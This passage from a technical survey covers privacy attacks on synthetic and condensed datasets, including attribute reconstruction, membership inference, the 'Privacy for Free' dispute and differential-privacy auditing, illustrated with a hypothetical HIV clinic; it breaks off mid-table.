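Golob and colleagues later tested the method on eight yes-or-no columns and found no advantage over ordinary predictors. On all eight, even its gap between members and holdout records was smaller than a nearest-neighbour attack's. But they kept people's real values, so population patterns helped the predictors. They also averaged over many generators, some of which released real records that a nearest-neighbour attack could look up. The two studies therefore do not contradict each other. Linear reconstruction is strongest when a large release reproduces many statistics accurately.

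### When the release has lost the relationship

A low R² may show only that the release does not preserve the relationship between the known and hidden columns. The clinic's IndHist generator fills each column independently, so R² will be about 0 even if the word "Iceland" appears in the release and identifies the woman.

CTGAN had similar results in tests by Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher. Attacks on it were close to chance, but its releases never reproduced the real data's statistics to within 20% error, the researchers' rough standard of usefulness.

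An evaluator can check for this by training the same model on real data. If R² is 0.6 with real data and 0.02 with the release, the release has lost the relationship. If it is 0.02 with both, the known columns barely predict the hidden one, so the standard attack would have learned little even from the real data. The low value does not show that individual records are safe in either case.

A single predictor may also miss information that remains in the synthetic data. Golob and colleagues found that two differentially private generators badly distorted the columns of Californian housing data when ε was 1 or less. A regression model trained on the generators' output had an R² of 0 or below on real values, meaning it predicted them no better than the mean and often worse. But the researchers' attacks on the hidden columns beat guessing the mean for every release except the one from the generator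 MST with an ε of 0.1.

### Fourteen attacks on thirteen generators

Golob and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these attacks so far, after winning a 2025 competition organised by the US standards institute NIST. They tested 14 attacks on 13 methods of producing a release. Two of these methods edit real records instead of generating new ones. Cell suppression drops records with rare combinations of known values and publishes the rest unchanged, and rank swapping exchanges values between similar records. The five datasets were a modern census, a 1940 census, and data on housing, business owners and diabetes. The attacker had only the release and the target's known columns.

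For columns with categories, they weighted each correct guess by how rare the value was:

Score = 100 × Σ (weights of correct guesses) / Σ (all weights), with weight = n / (number of records with that value)

Every distinct value then has the same total weight. If the clinic's patients came from four countries, an attacker who always guessed "England" would score 25, even if 95% of the patients were English. If only one patient came from Iceland, that patient would count as much as all the English patients together. This makes the score more sensitive than plain accuracy to the exposure of people with rare values, although population patterns still affect it.

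The generator mattered much more than the attack. On the US census data, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 16.0 against MST with an ε of 0.1 and 52.3 against cell suppression. Always guessing the most common value scored about 10. The strongest attack started from the random forest's guesses and adjusted them so that a person's hidden values were consistent with each other. It averaged 28.2 across the releases, compared with 26.5 for the random forest alone.

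The score also depended on what the attacker knew. The random forest scored 15.5 points higher when the attacker knew six demographic columns instead of three, but four more columns added only 2.7 points. An evaluator who assumes the attacker knows too little, or the wrong things, can therefore understate the risk.

The researchers then compared members with holdout records. They used 1,000 census records with income (high or low) as the hidden column and averaged the scores of three attacks.

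| Release | Members | Holdout records | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 |
| TabDDPM | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| Rank swapping | 81.4 | 68.3 | 13.1 |
| Synthpop | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 54.9 | 54.7 | 0.2 |
| MST, ε = 1,000 | 59.9 | 58.9 | 1.0 |

The attacker learned about as much about people outside the data from TabDDPM as from Synthpop, but TabDDPM also revealed additional information about its own members. Only the first three releases in the table had a difference clearly above zero. Golob and colleagues conclude that most successful reconstruction comes from population patterns, and that the diffusion model was the only synthetic generator that memorised individuals.

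That conclusion holds for systematic memorisation, but the test could have missed smaller leaks. A difference of 2.3 points for another generator, ARF, was not statistically significant. On similar Synthpop releases, Scassola and colleagues' membership attack clearly detected the most unusual record. Golob and colleagues note that a generator can memorise a few people without noticeably changing their average.

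They also varied ε from 0.1 to 1,000 for six differentially private generators. On the census data, raising ε from 0.1 to 10 increased the attack score by 5.7 to 11.4 points, depending on the generator. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 changed the score by between −0.9 and 3.4 points. The researchers explain that the score levels off because the generators build their releases mainly from simple statistics, such as how often pairs of values occur together. Once those statistics are accurate, removing more noise does little to help reconstruct a whole record.

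The levelling-off is a property of these six generators on the datasets tested, so it does not make ε = 10 safe in general. Membership attacks on two of the generators keep improving as ε rises to 1,000. Even a much smaller ε can reveal a lot. A clinic that published every patient's yes-or-no answer, reversing each one with a probability of 10%, would satisfy differential privacy with an ε of only about 2.2, yet 90% of the published answers would be true.

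Reconstruction and membership attacks also identify different people as vulnerable. For TabDDPM, the researchers ranked 10,000 members by how well an attack reconstructed their hidden values and by how close the nearest synthetic row was to their record. For 3,269 of them, one measure was above its median and the other below. If the measures were unrelated, this would be true of half the members, so the two are only moderately related.

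People flagged only by the distance signal tended to have ordinary known values, rare hidden values and a near-copy in the release. Those flagged only by reconstruction were more often women or members of racial minorities, and tended to have unusual known values, common hidden values and no near-copy. Some of this disagreement may reflect how predictable people are rather than how much their records leaked, since common hidden values are easier to guess. But an evaluator who runs only one kind of attack could miss people the other would find.

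### Whether population patterns can harm privacy

Researchers disagree about whether an accurate guess violates someone's privacy if it would have been just as accurate without their data. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021), ten experts on privacy and cryptography argue that it does not, and that to say otherwise "is to define science to be a privacy attack". For example, medical studies showed that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that a man smokes can infer that his risk is higher. The studies did not violate his privacy, since researchers could have completed them before he was born.

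One study predicted voters' ethnicity from their names and addresses. Its predictions were as accurate with differentially private census data as with the older data, and it presented this as a sign of weak protection. Bun and colleagues reply that differential privacy is meant to preserve such patterns while hiding each person's contribution. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) raises a related problem. If one judges a release by how much it changes an attacker's beliefs about a person, any general knowledge it provides counts as a privacy violation.

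Jayaraman and Evans answer that the pattern itself may not be public. If an insurer learns from a hospital's release how to infer a diagnosis from age, address and prescriptions, it can use this against people who were never patients there. The harm is the same whether or not the person's own record contributed. People also have less control over this inference than over a leak of their own record, because staying out of the data does not stop other people's records from revealing the pattern.

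Both sides can accept the same measurements. The attack's success on holdout records shows how much can be inferred from the release about people in general, and the extra success on members shows how much more can be inferred about them because their records were used. A better generator can reduce that extra disclosure while keeping the useful patterns. To prevent harmful inferences from the patterns themselves, the hospital has to leave out columns, make the relationships between columns less precise or restrict who can use the data, all of which also limit research.

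General patterns are harder to distinguish from information about individuals when groups are small. A relationship found in 10,000 patients reveals almost nothing specific about any one of them, but a pattern among the clinic's three patients from one village is close to a copy of their records. Snoke suggests that group size could help decide which inferences are acceptable, along with the harm they could cause and how vulnerable the people are. These are policy decisions that can't be made from R² or any other attack score.

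## Attacks on condensed datasets

The attacks described so far target generators that imitate the real data, not condensed rows. Most of the evidence on whether condensed rows leak comes from photographs, especially CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, such as cats and dogs, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

### How real records enter artificial rows

Training a complete model after every adjustment would be slow, so most condensation methods match something cheaper.

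Distribution matching passes the real and the artificial rows of one class through a network with random weights, which turns each row into a list of numbers called features. It then adjusts the artificial rows to minimise the squared distance between the two average features, and repeats this with many random networks:

‖ (1/n) Σ ψ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ ψ(sⱼ) ‖²

Here ψ is the random network, the xᵢ are the n real records of the class and the sⱼ are the m artificial ones. Each real record has a weight of 1/n, so a record in a class of two has far more weight than one in a large class.

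A gradient is the direction in which training would move a network's weights. Gradient matching computes one gradient from real rows and one from artificial rows, then adjusts the artificial rows until the two match. A record that the network gets badly wrong usually produces a larger gradient, so an unusual patient can have more influence in gradient matching than in a plain average.

Trajectory matching first trains networks on the real data, saving their weights along the way. It then trains one of these saved networks for a few steps on the artificial rows and adjusts the rows so that the network's weights end up close to those saved later in the real-data run. Chen and Selvan (2025) explain in *A Discrepancy-Based Perspective on Dataset Condensation* that both runs have to start from the same weights, because otherwise the distance between their weights would mean little. If the real-data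 network has memorised a record by the later point, the artificial rows may pick up traces of it.

All of these methods improve the rows step by step, so they need rows to start from. These can be random noise, public data or real records from the private dataset. The choice matters a great deal, and a simplified case shows why. If the random networks are linear, distribution matching reduces to matching column averages, and each starting row s′ⱼ becomes

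sⱼ = s′ⱼ − (average of the starting rows) + (average of the real rows)

Suppose the HIV clinic condenses its 1,000 records into 50 rows and happens to start from 50 real patients, including the woman born in Iceland. With invented averages, her row changes like this:

| | Her record | Average of starting rows | Average of all patients | Condensed row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 47 | 44 | 45 | 48 |
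| Weight (kg) | 59 | 73 | 72 | 58 |
| CD4 count | 180 | 500 | 490 | 170 |

The clinic would be publishing her record with small errors. If she were not among the starting rows, her CD4 count would affect the release only through the average of all patients, which it lowers by about 0.3. Real networks are not linear, so matching also transfers information about combinations of columns, but a starting row can still remain largely unchanged.

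### The claim of "privacy for free"

Dong, Zhao and Lyu (2022) argued in *Privacy for Free* that condensation, which researchers had designed to speed up training, also protects privacy. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. In the paper's scenario, a company condenses its customers' data and sends the result to a server that trains a model on it. The attacker sees both the condensed data and the model.

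The paper's proof covers distribution matching with linear networks. Removing one of n real records moves their average by an amount on the order of 1/n. This shifts all m condensed records, so the effect on a model trained on them is on the order of m/n. If 50,000 photographs are condensed to 500, m/n is 0.01.

Dong and colleagues also ran membership attacks, including LiRA, in which the attacker trains shadow models with and without a record and checks which group's confidence on that record is closer to the target model's. The attacks had almost no advantage over random guessing, and the condensed images did not look like the real ones.

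### The reply from Carlini, Feldman and Nasr

The same year, Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022), in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, disputed both the experiments and the proof. Their best-known objection concerns the baseline. Dong and colleagues had compared their method with the crudest form of condensation, training on about 1% of the real photographs, picked at random. They reported an attack advantage of 92.8% for this baseline and 1.06 ± 1.20% for distribution matching.

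The two figures came from different tests. The test of distribution matching used all 50,000 photographs as candidates, about half of them members. The test of the baseline used only the photographs that had been picked and an equal number that had not, so the attack only had to recognise photographs on which the model had trained directly.

When Carlini and colleagues tested the baseline on all 50,000 photographs, its advantage was 1.6%. It could not have been much higher, because the model contains no information about unpicked members. They put the ceiling at 2%, which fits 500 picked photographs among about 25,000 members. Distribution matching's 1.06% is not significantly lower than 1.6%, so the experiment is not good evidence that the method is more private than training on a small set of real photographs.

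The baseline releases 500 real photographs, but this barely affects the average, as with the 300 exposed hospital patients. The original 92.8% measured the risk to the photographs that had been picked. Dong and colleagues also ran the restricted test on distribution matching that started from real photographs, and the attack did about as well there as on the baseline.

The second dispute concerned a figure that Dong and colleagues called the empirical ε. They ran an attack, took one point on its ROC curve and calculated

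ε̂ = ln(TPR / FPR) = 2.30

An ε̂ of 2.30 means that the TPR was about ten times the FPR. It was used like a guarantee, to compare condensation with generators that have a proven ε. But ε̂ is not an upper limit on the true ε, because another attack or another target might give a higher ratio. It is also an average over all candidates. Suppose an attacker can tell with certainty whether a record is a member for 10% of members and 10% of non-members, and labels a random half of the remaining records as members. The TPR is then 0.55 and the FPR 0.45, so ε̂ is only 0.2, although the attacker is certain about a tenth of the members.

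ε̂ is also not a valid lower limit, because it comes from a single point in a single run and could be due to chance. If ten members and one non-member score above the threshold, ε̂ is 2.3, but one more non-member above it would lower ε̂ to 1.6. A valid lower limit needs a confidence interval, which earlier work had used but this calculation did not.

To show what an average can miss, Carlini and colleagues built two datasets that differed in one photograph. Both contained nine ordinary CIFAR-10 classes and a tenth class with one photograph in one dataset and two in the other. They condensed each dataset many times, trained classifiers on the results and measured how the classifiers responded to the extra photograph. From these responses, they could tell the two datasets apart every time.

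The attack works because the extra photograph supplies half of its class average instead of one part in 5,000. Differential privacy with a small ε would have made the two cases hard to distinguish, so distribution matching does not provide it. The paper describes the starting images only as random. If they were random noise, the leak came entirely through the matching. Such a small class is artificial for photographs, but a hospital that condenses its records by diagnosis may well have a diagnosis with only two patients.

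They object that the linear case in the proof is too simple to matter. As in the clinic example, the method only shifts the starting rows to a new average. If the starting rows are a random sample of the real ones, their average is already close to the real average, so they hardly change. The proof then shows little more than that records left out of the sample have little influence. It also assumes that training picks a model at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the model's error rises. That procedure is already differentially private if the error is bounded, so the assumption supplies much of the privacy that the proof was meant to establish.

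Finally, the privacy came with a loss of accuracy. A model trained on the condensed photographs was 59% accurate, whereas the best models trained on all of CIFAR-10 exceed 96%. Earlier researchers had reached 64% and 66% with DP-SGD, a training method that limits each record's gradient and adds noise, at a proven ε of 2 and with an attack advantage below 0.8%. However, DP-SGD produces a model rather than a dataset, so it can't directly replace condensation for a hospital that wants to publish records.

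### Testing the most exposed photographs

In *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) tested the attack on canaries instead of averaging over all photographs. They made the canaries by choosing 500 photographs at random and giving them wrong labels, such as "dog" for a cat. A network cannot predict such a label from general patterns, so it has to memorise the photograph. The other 49,500 photographs were always in the original data. For each method, they trained 32 shadow models and attacked them with LiRA. Each canary was in the original data for 16 of the 32 models.

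This amounts to 8,000 tests on members and 8,000 on non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% allows eight false positives. The table shows the results for condensed sets of 1,000 images per class. DSA matches gradients, while MTT and DATM match trajectories. The table omits combinations that did not produce a useful model.

| Method | Starting images | Model accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching | Private | 84.33% | 18.02% |
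| Distribution matching | Public | 75.00% | 0.18% |
| Distribution matching | Noise | 72.52% | 0.24% |
| DSA | Private | 84.43% | 17.74% |
| MTT | Private | 81.81% | 1.51% |
| MTT | Public | 80.42% | 0.18% |
| DATM | Private | 84.54% | 1.29% |

Even the 0.24% may not be due to chance alone, since it corresponds to about 19 detected members where chance would give about eight, though the 8,000 tests reuse the same 500 photographs and are not independent. Still, starting distribution matching from noise instead of private photographs removed almost all of its measured leakage.

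Zhao and Zhang then separated the canaries that had served as starting images from the members that had not:

| Method | TPR, other members | TPR, starting images |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching | 0.16% | 88.89% |
| DSA | 0.09% | 88.70% |
| MTT | 0.11% | 7.02% |
| DATM | 0.24% | 36.05% |

Condensation started from about a fifth of the photographs in each class, and a fifth of 88.89% is close to the overall 18.02%. The same calculation for DATM would give about 7%, not 1.29%. DATM's starting images must have included only about 3% of the canaries, so its low overall figure is a poor measure of the risk to someone whose record is used as a starting point.

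The matching itself leaked little, for reasons that differ by method. Distribution matching uses untrained networks, which have memorised nothing, and the mislabelled photographs were only about 1% of the data, too few to shift a class average much. DSA trains its networks for only a few steps. MTT and DATM copied the early and middle parts of training, before the networks trained on the real data had memorised the canaries. A method that copies later stages might leak more.

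These explanations also limit what the result shows. Mislabelled photographs are excellent canaries for a network trained directly on them, but they are a poor test of a class average, where each is one of thousands of photographs. The two-photograph class is a much harder test of distribution matching, and the attack succeeded on it every time.

### Visible photographs that the attack missed

The low score for MTT with private starting images is also misleading because many of its condensed images visibly resembled the private photographs they started from. Anyone who downloaded the condensed images could have recognised the originals, yet the attack detected only 1.51% of the mislabelled members.

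LiRA had queried only the model trained on the condensed images, not the images themselves. That model had memorised the altered version of a mislabelled cat, but it responded to the original photograph much as it did to any other cat. Zhao and Zhang suggest that trajectory matching distorts the photographs in ways that the attack's ordinary variations, such as mirroring and cropping, do not reproduce. A failed attack on a model trained on a release is therefore weak evidence about the privacy of the release itself. An attacker who has the released data can inspect it directly and train any number of models on it.

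A network trained only on synthetic images can still reveal who was in the private data. In data-free knowledge distillation, a "teacher" network trains on the private photographs, a generator produces synthetic images, and a second network learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs on them. The second network never sees a private photograph, but LiRA identified 43.38% of the mislabelled members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The teacher's outputs had passed on what it memorised, even through images that don't resemble the private ones. One synthetic image looked nothing like a particular private photograph, yet the teacher gave the two almost identical outputs. Some condensation methods publish a network's graded outputs as labels, and these labels might carry similar traces.

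### An attack on hidden layers

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Black Box into White Box*, start from the published images and report far more leakage. Their attacker works as follows:

1. They train a local model on the distilled images.
2. They collect an auxiliary set of real photographs with labels saying which are members.
3. They pass these photographs through the local model and record the output of every layer, not just the final one.
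4. They train a second network to tell members from non-members by these outputs, and apply it to new photographs.

The reasoning is that trajectory matching makes a model trained on the distilled data follow the private model's training path, so the attacker can inspect a close copy of the private model. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for five trajectory-matching methods that used ResNet18 during distillation.

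| Method | 100 images per class: accuracy | AUROC | 1,000 images per class: accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTT | 54.6% | 0.77 | 64.3% | 0.89 |
| FTD | 67.5% | 0.88 | 77.8% | 0.95 |
| SeqMatch | 70.5% | 0.90 | 77.9% | 0.92 |
| DATM | 76.4% | 0.97 | 82.5% | 0.97 |
| SelMatch | 78.2% | 0.95 | 83.2% | 0.98 |

Most of the attack's success came from the hidden layers. In one test on CIFAR-10, leaving them out reduced the AUROC from 0.94 to 0.71 and the TPR at 0.1% FPR from 53.1% to 3.3%.

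How much of this is leakage depends on which photographs served as members and non-members. Chen and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training photographs at random, distilled 80% of them, and put the other 20% into the auxiliary set "as the member samples". The problem is that, read literally, this means the photographs labelled as members were not used to make the distilled data.

The paper does not spell out where the non-members came from, but it names CINIC-10 as the auxiliary collection for CIFAR-10. CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10 with shrunken photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection. If the members came from CIFAR-10 and the non-members mostly from ImageNet, the second network could score well by recognising which collection a photograph came from, the population mismatch that can inflate any membership score. (CINIC-10 also contains CIFAR-10's own photographs. Unless Chen and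 colleagues removed them, some "non-members" were really members, which would lower the score.)

The results fit either explanation. Hidden layers respond to textures and shapes, which could reveal a memorised photograph or a difference in how two collections were made, and a more accurate local model might be better at detecting both. On TinyImageNet, where the auxiliary photographs came from the closely related ImageNet, the AUROC never exceeded 0.87, but the local models were also much less accurate.

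The size of the effect is another reason for caution. With 1,000 distilled images, the attack on DATM had a TPR of 76% at an FPR of 0.1%. If that holds for the 40,000 photographs that were distilled, the attacker could identify about 30,000 of them. At most 1,000 can have been starting images, and Zhao and Zhang found almost no trace of members that were not starting images. Hidden layers give an attacker more information than the confidence scores LiRA uses, so a leak on this scale is possible. A convincing test would use the photographs that were distilled as members and CIFAR-10's test photographs as non-members, and would repeat the attack on a release made from other photographs.

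The study's attacker could usually tell which of 20 combinations of distillation method and network had produced a release from how a model's error fell as it trained on that release. Accuracy was above 75% in most tests, where guessing would give 5%, so a publisher can't count on keeping the method secret. The study also reports recovering private photographs, but it counts a recovered image as a member if the private model assigns it to the intended class. A new picture of a frog would therefore pass even if it was never in the private data.

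### Whether useful condensed data must leak

Chen and colleagues conclude that high-quality condensed data probably cannot be produced without a loss of privacy. Their scores rise with the accuracy of the local model, but the doubt about the non-members also applies to that trend. Zhao and Zhang's cleaner comparison gives less uniform results. Replacing private starting images with public ones lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points for distribution matching, but by only 1.4 points for MTT. For MTT, it also reduced the measured leakage to near chance. The resulting images showed no obvious resemblance to private photographs.

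Most of the leakage that these attacks reliably detected therefore came from the starting rows, and a good method can sometimes work without private ones. That does not make the matching safe, as the two-photograph class shows. Replacing private starting rows also requires suitable public data. Zhao and Zhang's public images were CINIC-10 photographs of the same ten kinds of object. A hospital would need public patient records with the same columns and diagnoses.

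They also compared these methods with DP-SGD. A model trained with very little noise reached 83.26% accuracy and a TPR of 0.40%, and took about a hundredth of the computing time of MTT with public images. They concluded that none of the alternatives offers a better overall trade-off than DP-SGD. But the model's ε was about 44 million, so its formal guarantee is worthless, and the evidence for its privacy comes from the same kind of attack used to test MTT.

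### Condensation with a proven limit

Differentially private condensation adds noise whenever it uses the real data. It cannot start from private records, because a starting record could appear almost unchanged in the released data. Earlier methods therefore started from random noise and added more during gradient or distribution matching, which made the images less useful.

*DP-GENG* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from better images while keeping the privacy guarantee. A generator trained on public photographs first produces a large set of artificial ones under differential privacy. The method then starts from representative images in this set and trains its feature networks on the same set. Neither step uses more of the privacy budget, because neither uses the private photographs again.

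The matching step uses the private photographs again. It caps the size of each photograph's features, averages them and adds noise, so that no single photograph can move the average far enough to stand out. Another network, also trained on the private data with noise, keeps the condensed images within their class. The overall ε covers all three uses of the private photographs.

With 50 images per class on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of models trained on the results was:

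| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| PSG (gradient matching with noise) | 35.9% | 47.2% |
| NDPDC (distribution matching with noise) | 42.6% | 53.9% |
| DP-GENG | 55.9% | 65.5% |

Ordinary distribution matching, which has no privacy guarantee, reached 63.0% accuracy. DP-GENG scored higher at ε = 10, but its generator brings in knowledge from public photographs that the ordinary method lacks, so the comparison does not show that privacy leaves accuracy unaffected. The starting images alone raised DP-GENG's accuracy from 53.2% to 60.8% in a test without the additional network. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and far fewer photographs in each, DP-GENG reached 32.3% at ε = 10, compared with 43.6% for ordinary distribution matching. Hiding one member of a smaller class takes more noise, so the guarantee reduces accuracy most for rare groups, which have the greatest need for it.

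LiRA had a true-positive rate of 0.14% at a 0.1% false-positive rate against DP-GENG at ε = 10. Shi and colleagues say the attack results validate their privacy accounting, but a weak attack could also score near chance on a method with an error in its privacy proof. Ordinary distribution matching has no such proof, and LiRA still reached only 0.82% against it in the same comparison.

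## What differential privacy guarantees, and how attacks test it

DP-GENG's condensed images come with a proven ε of 1 or 10, which limits how well any attack on them can work. But an ε of 10 still allows almost perfect attacks, and the limit holds only if the proof and the code are correct. Researchers check this by attacking the generator themselves and calculating the smallest ε consistent with the attack's success.

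### From ε to a limit on every attack

In the membership game, let S be the set of all releases to which the attacker answers "member". The TPR is then the probability that the generator produces a release in S when the candidate's record is in the data, and the FPR is the same probability when it is not. Putting these into the definition of differential privacy gives

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The definition also holds with the two datasets swapped, and for the releases to which the attacker answers "non-member". This gives the mirror image:

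1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ

Adding the two inequalities and solving for TPR − FPR gives

Advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

If δ is 0, the inequalities keep the ROC curve below two straight lines. One line rises from the bottom left corner with a slope of e^ε, and the other runs into the top right corner with a slope of e^−ε. They meet at an FPR of 1/(1 + e^ε), and the area under them is the highest possible AUROC:

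AUROC ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

| ε (with δ = 0) | Highest advantage | Highest AUROC | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2.6 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 13.5% | 1.3% |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.9997 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

A δ of 0.00001 would barely change these figures. The limits apply to each person, so they also apply to averages over many people, apart from sampling error.

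A hospital with an ε of 2.6 can't claim that its proof keeps attackers close to guessing, because the proof allows an AUROC of 0.93. A test that reports an AUROC of 0.51 is much more reassuring, but its result applies only to one attack on the people and dataset tested, while the proof covers every attack, record and dataset.

If δ is 0, the limit also means that a release can multiply someone's estimate of the odds that a person is a member by at most e^ε. Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 1% chance that a woman attends the HIV clinic. The release could raise this to at most 2.7% if ε is 1, 12% if ε is 2.6, and 97% if ε is 8.

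Real generators can be much safer than these limits suggest. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) gives the example of a program that adds normally distributed noise to a number, with a standard deviation equal to the largest change one person can cause. This program satisfies differential privacy with an ε of 4.38 and a δ of 0.00001, for which the formula above allows an advantage of 0.98. The best possible attack has an advantage of only 0.38, because the noise rarely takes the extreme values that make ε so large. For the same kind of noise with an ε of 2.6 and the same δ, the best attack would have an advantage of about 0.25, while the formula allows 0.86.

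A release with a large ε may therefore still leak little. The success of attribute attacks levels off near an ε of 10, but this does not prove that an ε of 10 is safe.

### One limit for three kinds of attack

Many attackers already know that someone is in the data and want to learn something else. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) derives one limit on how well an attacker can single a person out, infer an attribute or reconstruct a record. The analysis assumes that the attacker knows the algorithm, everyone else's records and how likely each possible version of the target's record is.

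Let b be the probability that the attacker's best guess is right without the release. With the release, the probability is at most

1 − f(b)

Here f(x) is the smallest share of members that any membership attack can miss at an FPR of x. The limit is therefore the greatest height that the ROC curve can reach at an FPR of b. For a guarantee stated as (ε, δ), it is the smaller of these two numbers (and never more than 1):

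e^ε × b + δ  and  1 − e^−ε × (1 − δ − b)

The table applies this to the patient born in Iceland, with invented starting probabilities and a δ of 0.

| The attacker's goal | Success without the release | Limit for ε = 1 | Limit for ε = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single her out with a description that fits one candidate in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.27% | 1.3% |
| Guess her exact CD4 count | 0.2% | 0.54% | 2.7% |
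| Guess whether her CD4 count is low, as it is for 30% of similar patients | 70% | 89% | 98% |

For yes-or-no attributes such as the one in the last row, Kulynych and colleagues also derive a tighter limit. When δ is 0, this limit is the larger of b and e^ε/(1 + e^ε). It reduces the 89% to 73% and the 98% to 93%.

If only 20% of similar patients had a low count, a release with an ε of 1 could not improve the attacker's accuracy. The odds against a low count would start at 4 to 1, and the release could reduce them by a factor of at most 2.7, so "no" would remain the better guess whatever the release contained.

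Accuracy can hide the risk to people with rare values, however. Suppose 1% of patients have a certain infection and ε is 2.6. Answering "no" for every patient is correct 99% of the time, and no attack can be right more often. But the release could still raise an attacker's estimate of the probability that a particular patient has the infection from 1% to 12%. Kulynych and colleagues warn that a badly chosen baseline can make a risk look smaller than it is.

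Their method works best with the full curve f instead of a single pair of ε and δ. The state-level data from the 2020 US census has an ε of 10.6 at a δ of 10⁻¹⁰. Under a standard analysis, an attribute attack on this data could gain more than 99 percentage points over its baseline. A more careful older method lowers that limit to 73 points, and using the full curve lowers it to 52, without any change to the data. In a separate test on a text classifier, the more precise analysis let researchers add about 20% less noise at the same calculated risk, which raised the model's accuracy from 52% to 70%.

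### What ε leaves unlimited

The starting probability b reflects everything the attacker can work out from other people's records. Differential privacy does not limit such inferences, so a release may still let an attacker predict CD4 counts from another blood measure.

The protection also weakens as groups grow. One person's record can multiply the probability of a given release by up to e^ε, so k people's records can multiply it by up to e^(kε). For the clinic's three patients from one village, an ε of 1 per person becomes an ε of 3 for whatever they have in common. For 10,000 patients, the limit is too large to protect what they have in common.

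### What the guarantee depends on

A publisher first has to decide what counts as one record. Hospital tables often have one row per visit. If each row is protected with an ε of 1, the guarantee for a patient with twelve visits can be as weak as an ε of 12. Kulynych and colleagues point out a similar problem with language models, where a guarantee may protect only one document even if a person's secrets appear in several.

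Some guarantees compare datasets with and without one record, while others compare datasets in which one record replaces another. A replacement is one removal and one addition, so an ε of 1 for adding or removing a record becomes an ε of up to 2 for replacing one. In the version of the membership game described at the start, another patient replaces the candidate, so an evaluator who uses it to test an add-or-remove guarantee with an ε of 1 should use the limits for an ε of 2.

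The noise must match the sensitivity of the calculation, which is the most that one record can change the result. Suppose the clinic publishes the sum of its patients' CD4 counts and sets the noise assuming no count exceeds 1,500. If someone types 15,000 by mistake and the software does not cap it, that record changes the sum by ten times the assumed maximum. With Laplace noise, a common choice for such sums, that patient's ε is ten times the stated value.

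Every other step that reads the real data needs protection too. A generator can add the right noise to its counts and still reveal the Icelandic patient by copying the list of birthplaces from the real table. The total ε must account for all of these steps. Under the simplest rule, their ε values add up, so five steps with an ε of 0.5 each give a total of 2.5. Trial runs also count if the publisher uses their results to choose the final settings.

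The code then has to do what the proof describes, with fresh random numbers in every run. Even rounding can break a guarantee. Annamalai and colleagues cite earlier work that found a violation in MST caused by the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

### Running the inequality in reverse

A privacy audit uses the limits on TPR and FPR to test a generator. If an attack achieves a certain TPR and FPR, ε must be large enough to allow them:

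ε ≥ ln[ (TPR − δ) / FPR ]  and  ε ≥ ln[ (1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR) ]

A standard audit works like this:

1. The auditor chooses two datasets that differ in one record.
2. They run the generator many times on each.
3. An attack guesses which dataset each output came from.
4. The auditor counts the errors and calculates how high the true error rates could plausibly be.
5. They put these cautious rates into both formulas. The larger result is a lower bound on ε.

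The fourth step usually uses Clopper–Pearson intervals. The upper end of such an interval is the highest error rate at which the chance of seeing so few errors is still at least a chosen threshold, usually 2.5% or 5%.

Suppose an auditor makes 1,000 IndHist releases with the Icelandic patient's record and 1,000 without it. The word "Iceland" appears in 630 releases with her record and in none of the others. The measured FPR of zero would give an infinite ε, but with 1,000 runs of each kind, the true FPR could be as high as 0.37% and the true TPR as low as 60%. The audit therefore shows only that ε is at least ln(0.60/0.0037), or about 5.1, even though no finite ε is large enough for this generator at any sensible δ.

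Even a perfect attack would not raise the bound much. If the true error rate is p, the probability of no errors in 1,000 runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This equals 2.5% when p is 0.37%, which gives a lower bound on ε of ln(0.9963/0.0037), or 5.6. Using 5% instead of 2.5% gives 5.8. An audit of this size therefore could not show that a generator violates a stated ε of 6, even if the generator published the real data. To prove that ε is at least 10, a perfect attack would need about 81,000 runs of each kind.

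The "empirical ε" in the 2022 dispute over condensation lacked a confidence interval. A confidence interval protects auditors against lucky results, but only if they fix the attack and its threshold before the final count.

Auditors need far fewer runs if they know that the generator adds normally distributed noise, because this determines the shape of the best ROC curve and lets them calculate a much larger ε from the same error rates. Annamalai and colleagues estimate that about 22 observations would be enough to audit an ε of 10 this way. But a programming error can make the assumption about the noise false. In that case, a bound far above the stated ε still reveals a violation, though the bound's exact value may be wrong.

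### Errors that audits have found

Annamalai and colleagues audited two implementations each of PrivBayes, MST and DPWGAN. Each experiment used 10,000 trained generators, with 6,000 for training attacks that needed shadow models, 2,000 for choosing the threshold and 2,000 for the final count. Training the generators took between 35 minutes and 14 hours on a 32-core server. The table shows four results in which the lower bound exceeded the stated ε.

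| Generator | Stated ε | Lower bound from the audit | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes in DataSynthesizer, older version | 1 | 2.03 | Too little noise |
| PrivBayes in DataSynthesizer, older version | 2 | 3.92 | Too little noise |
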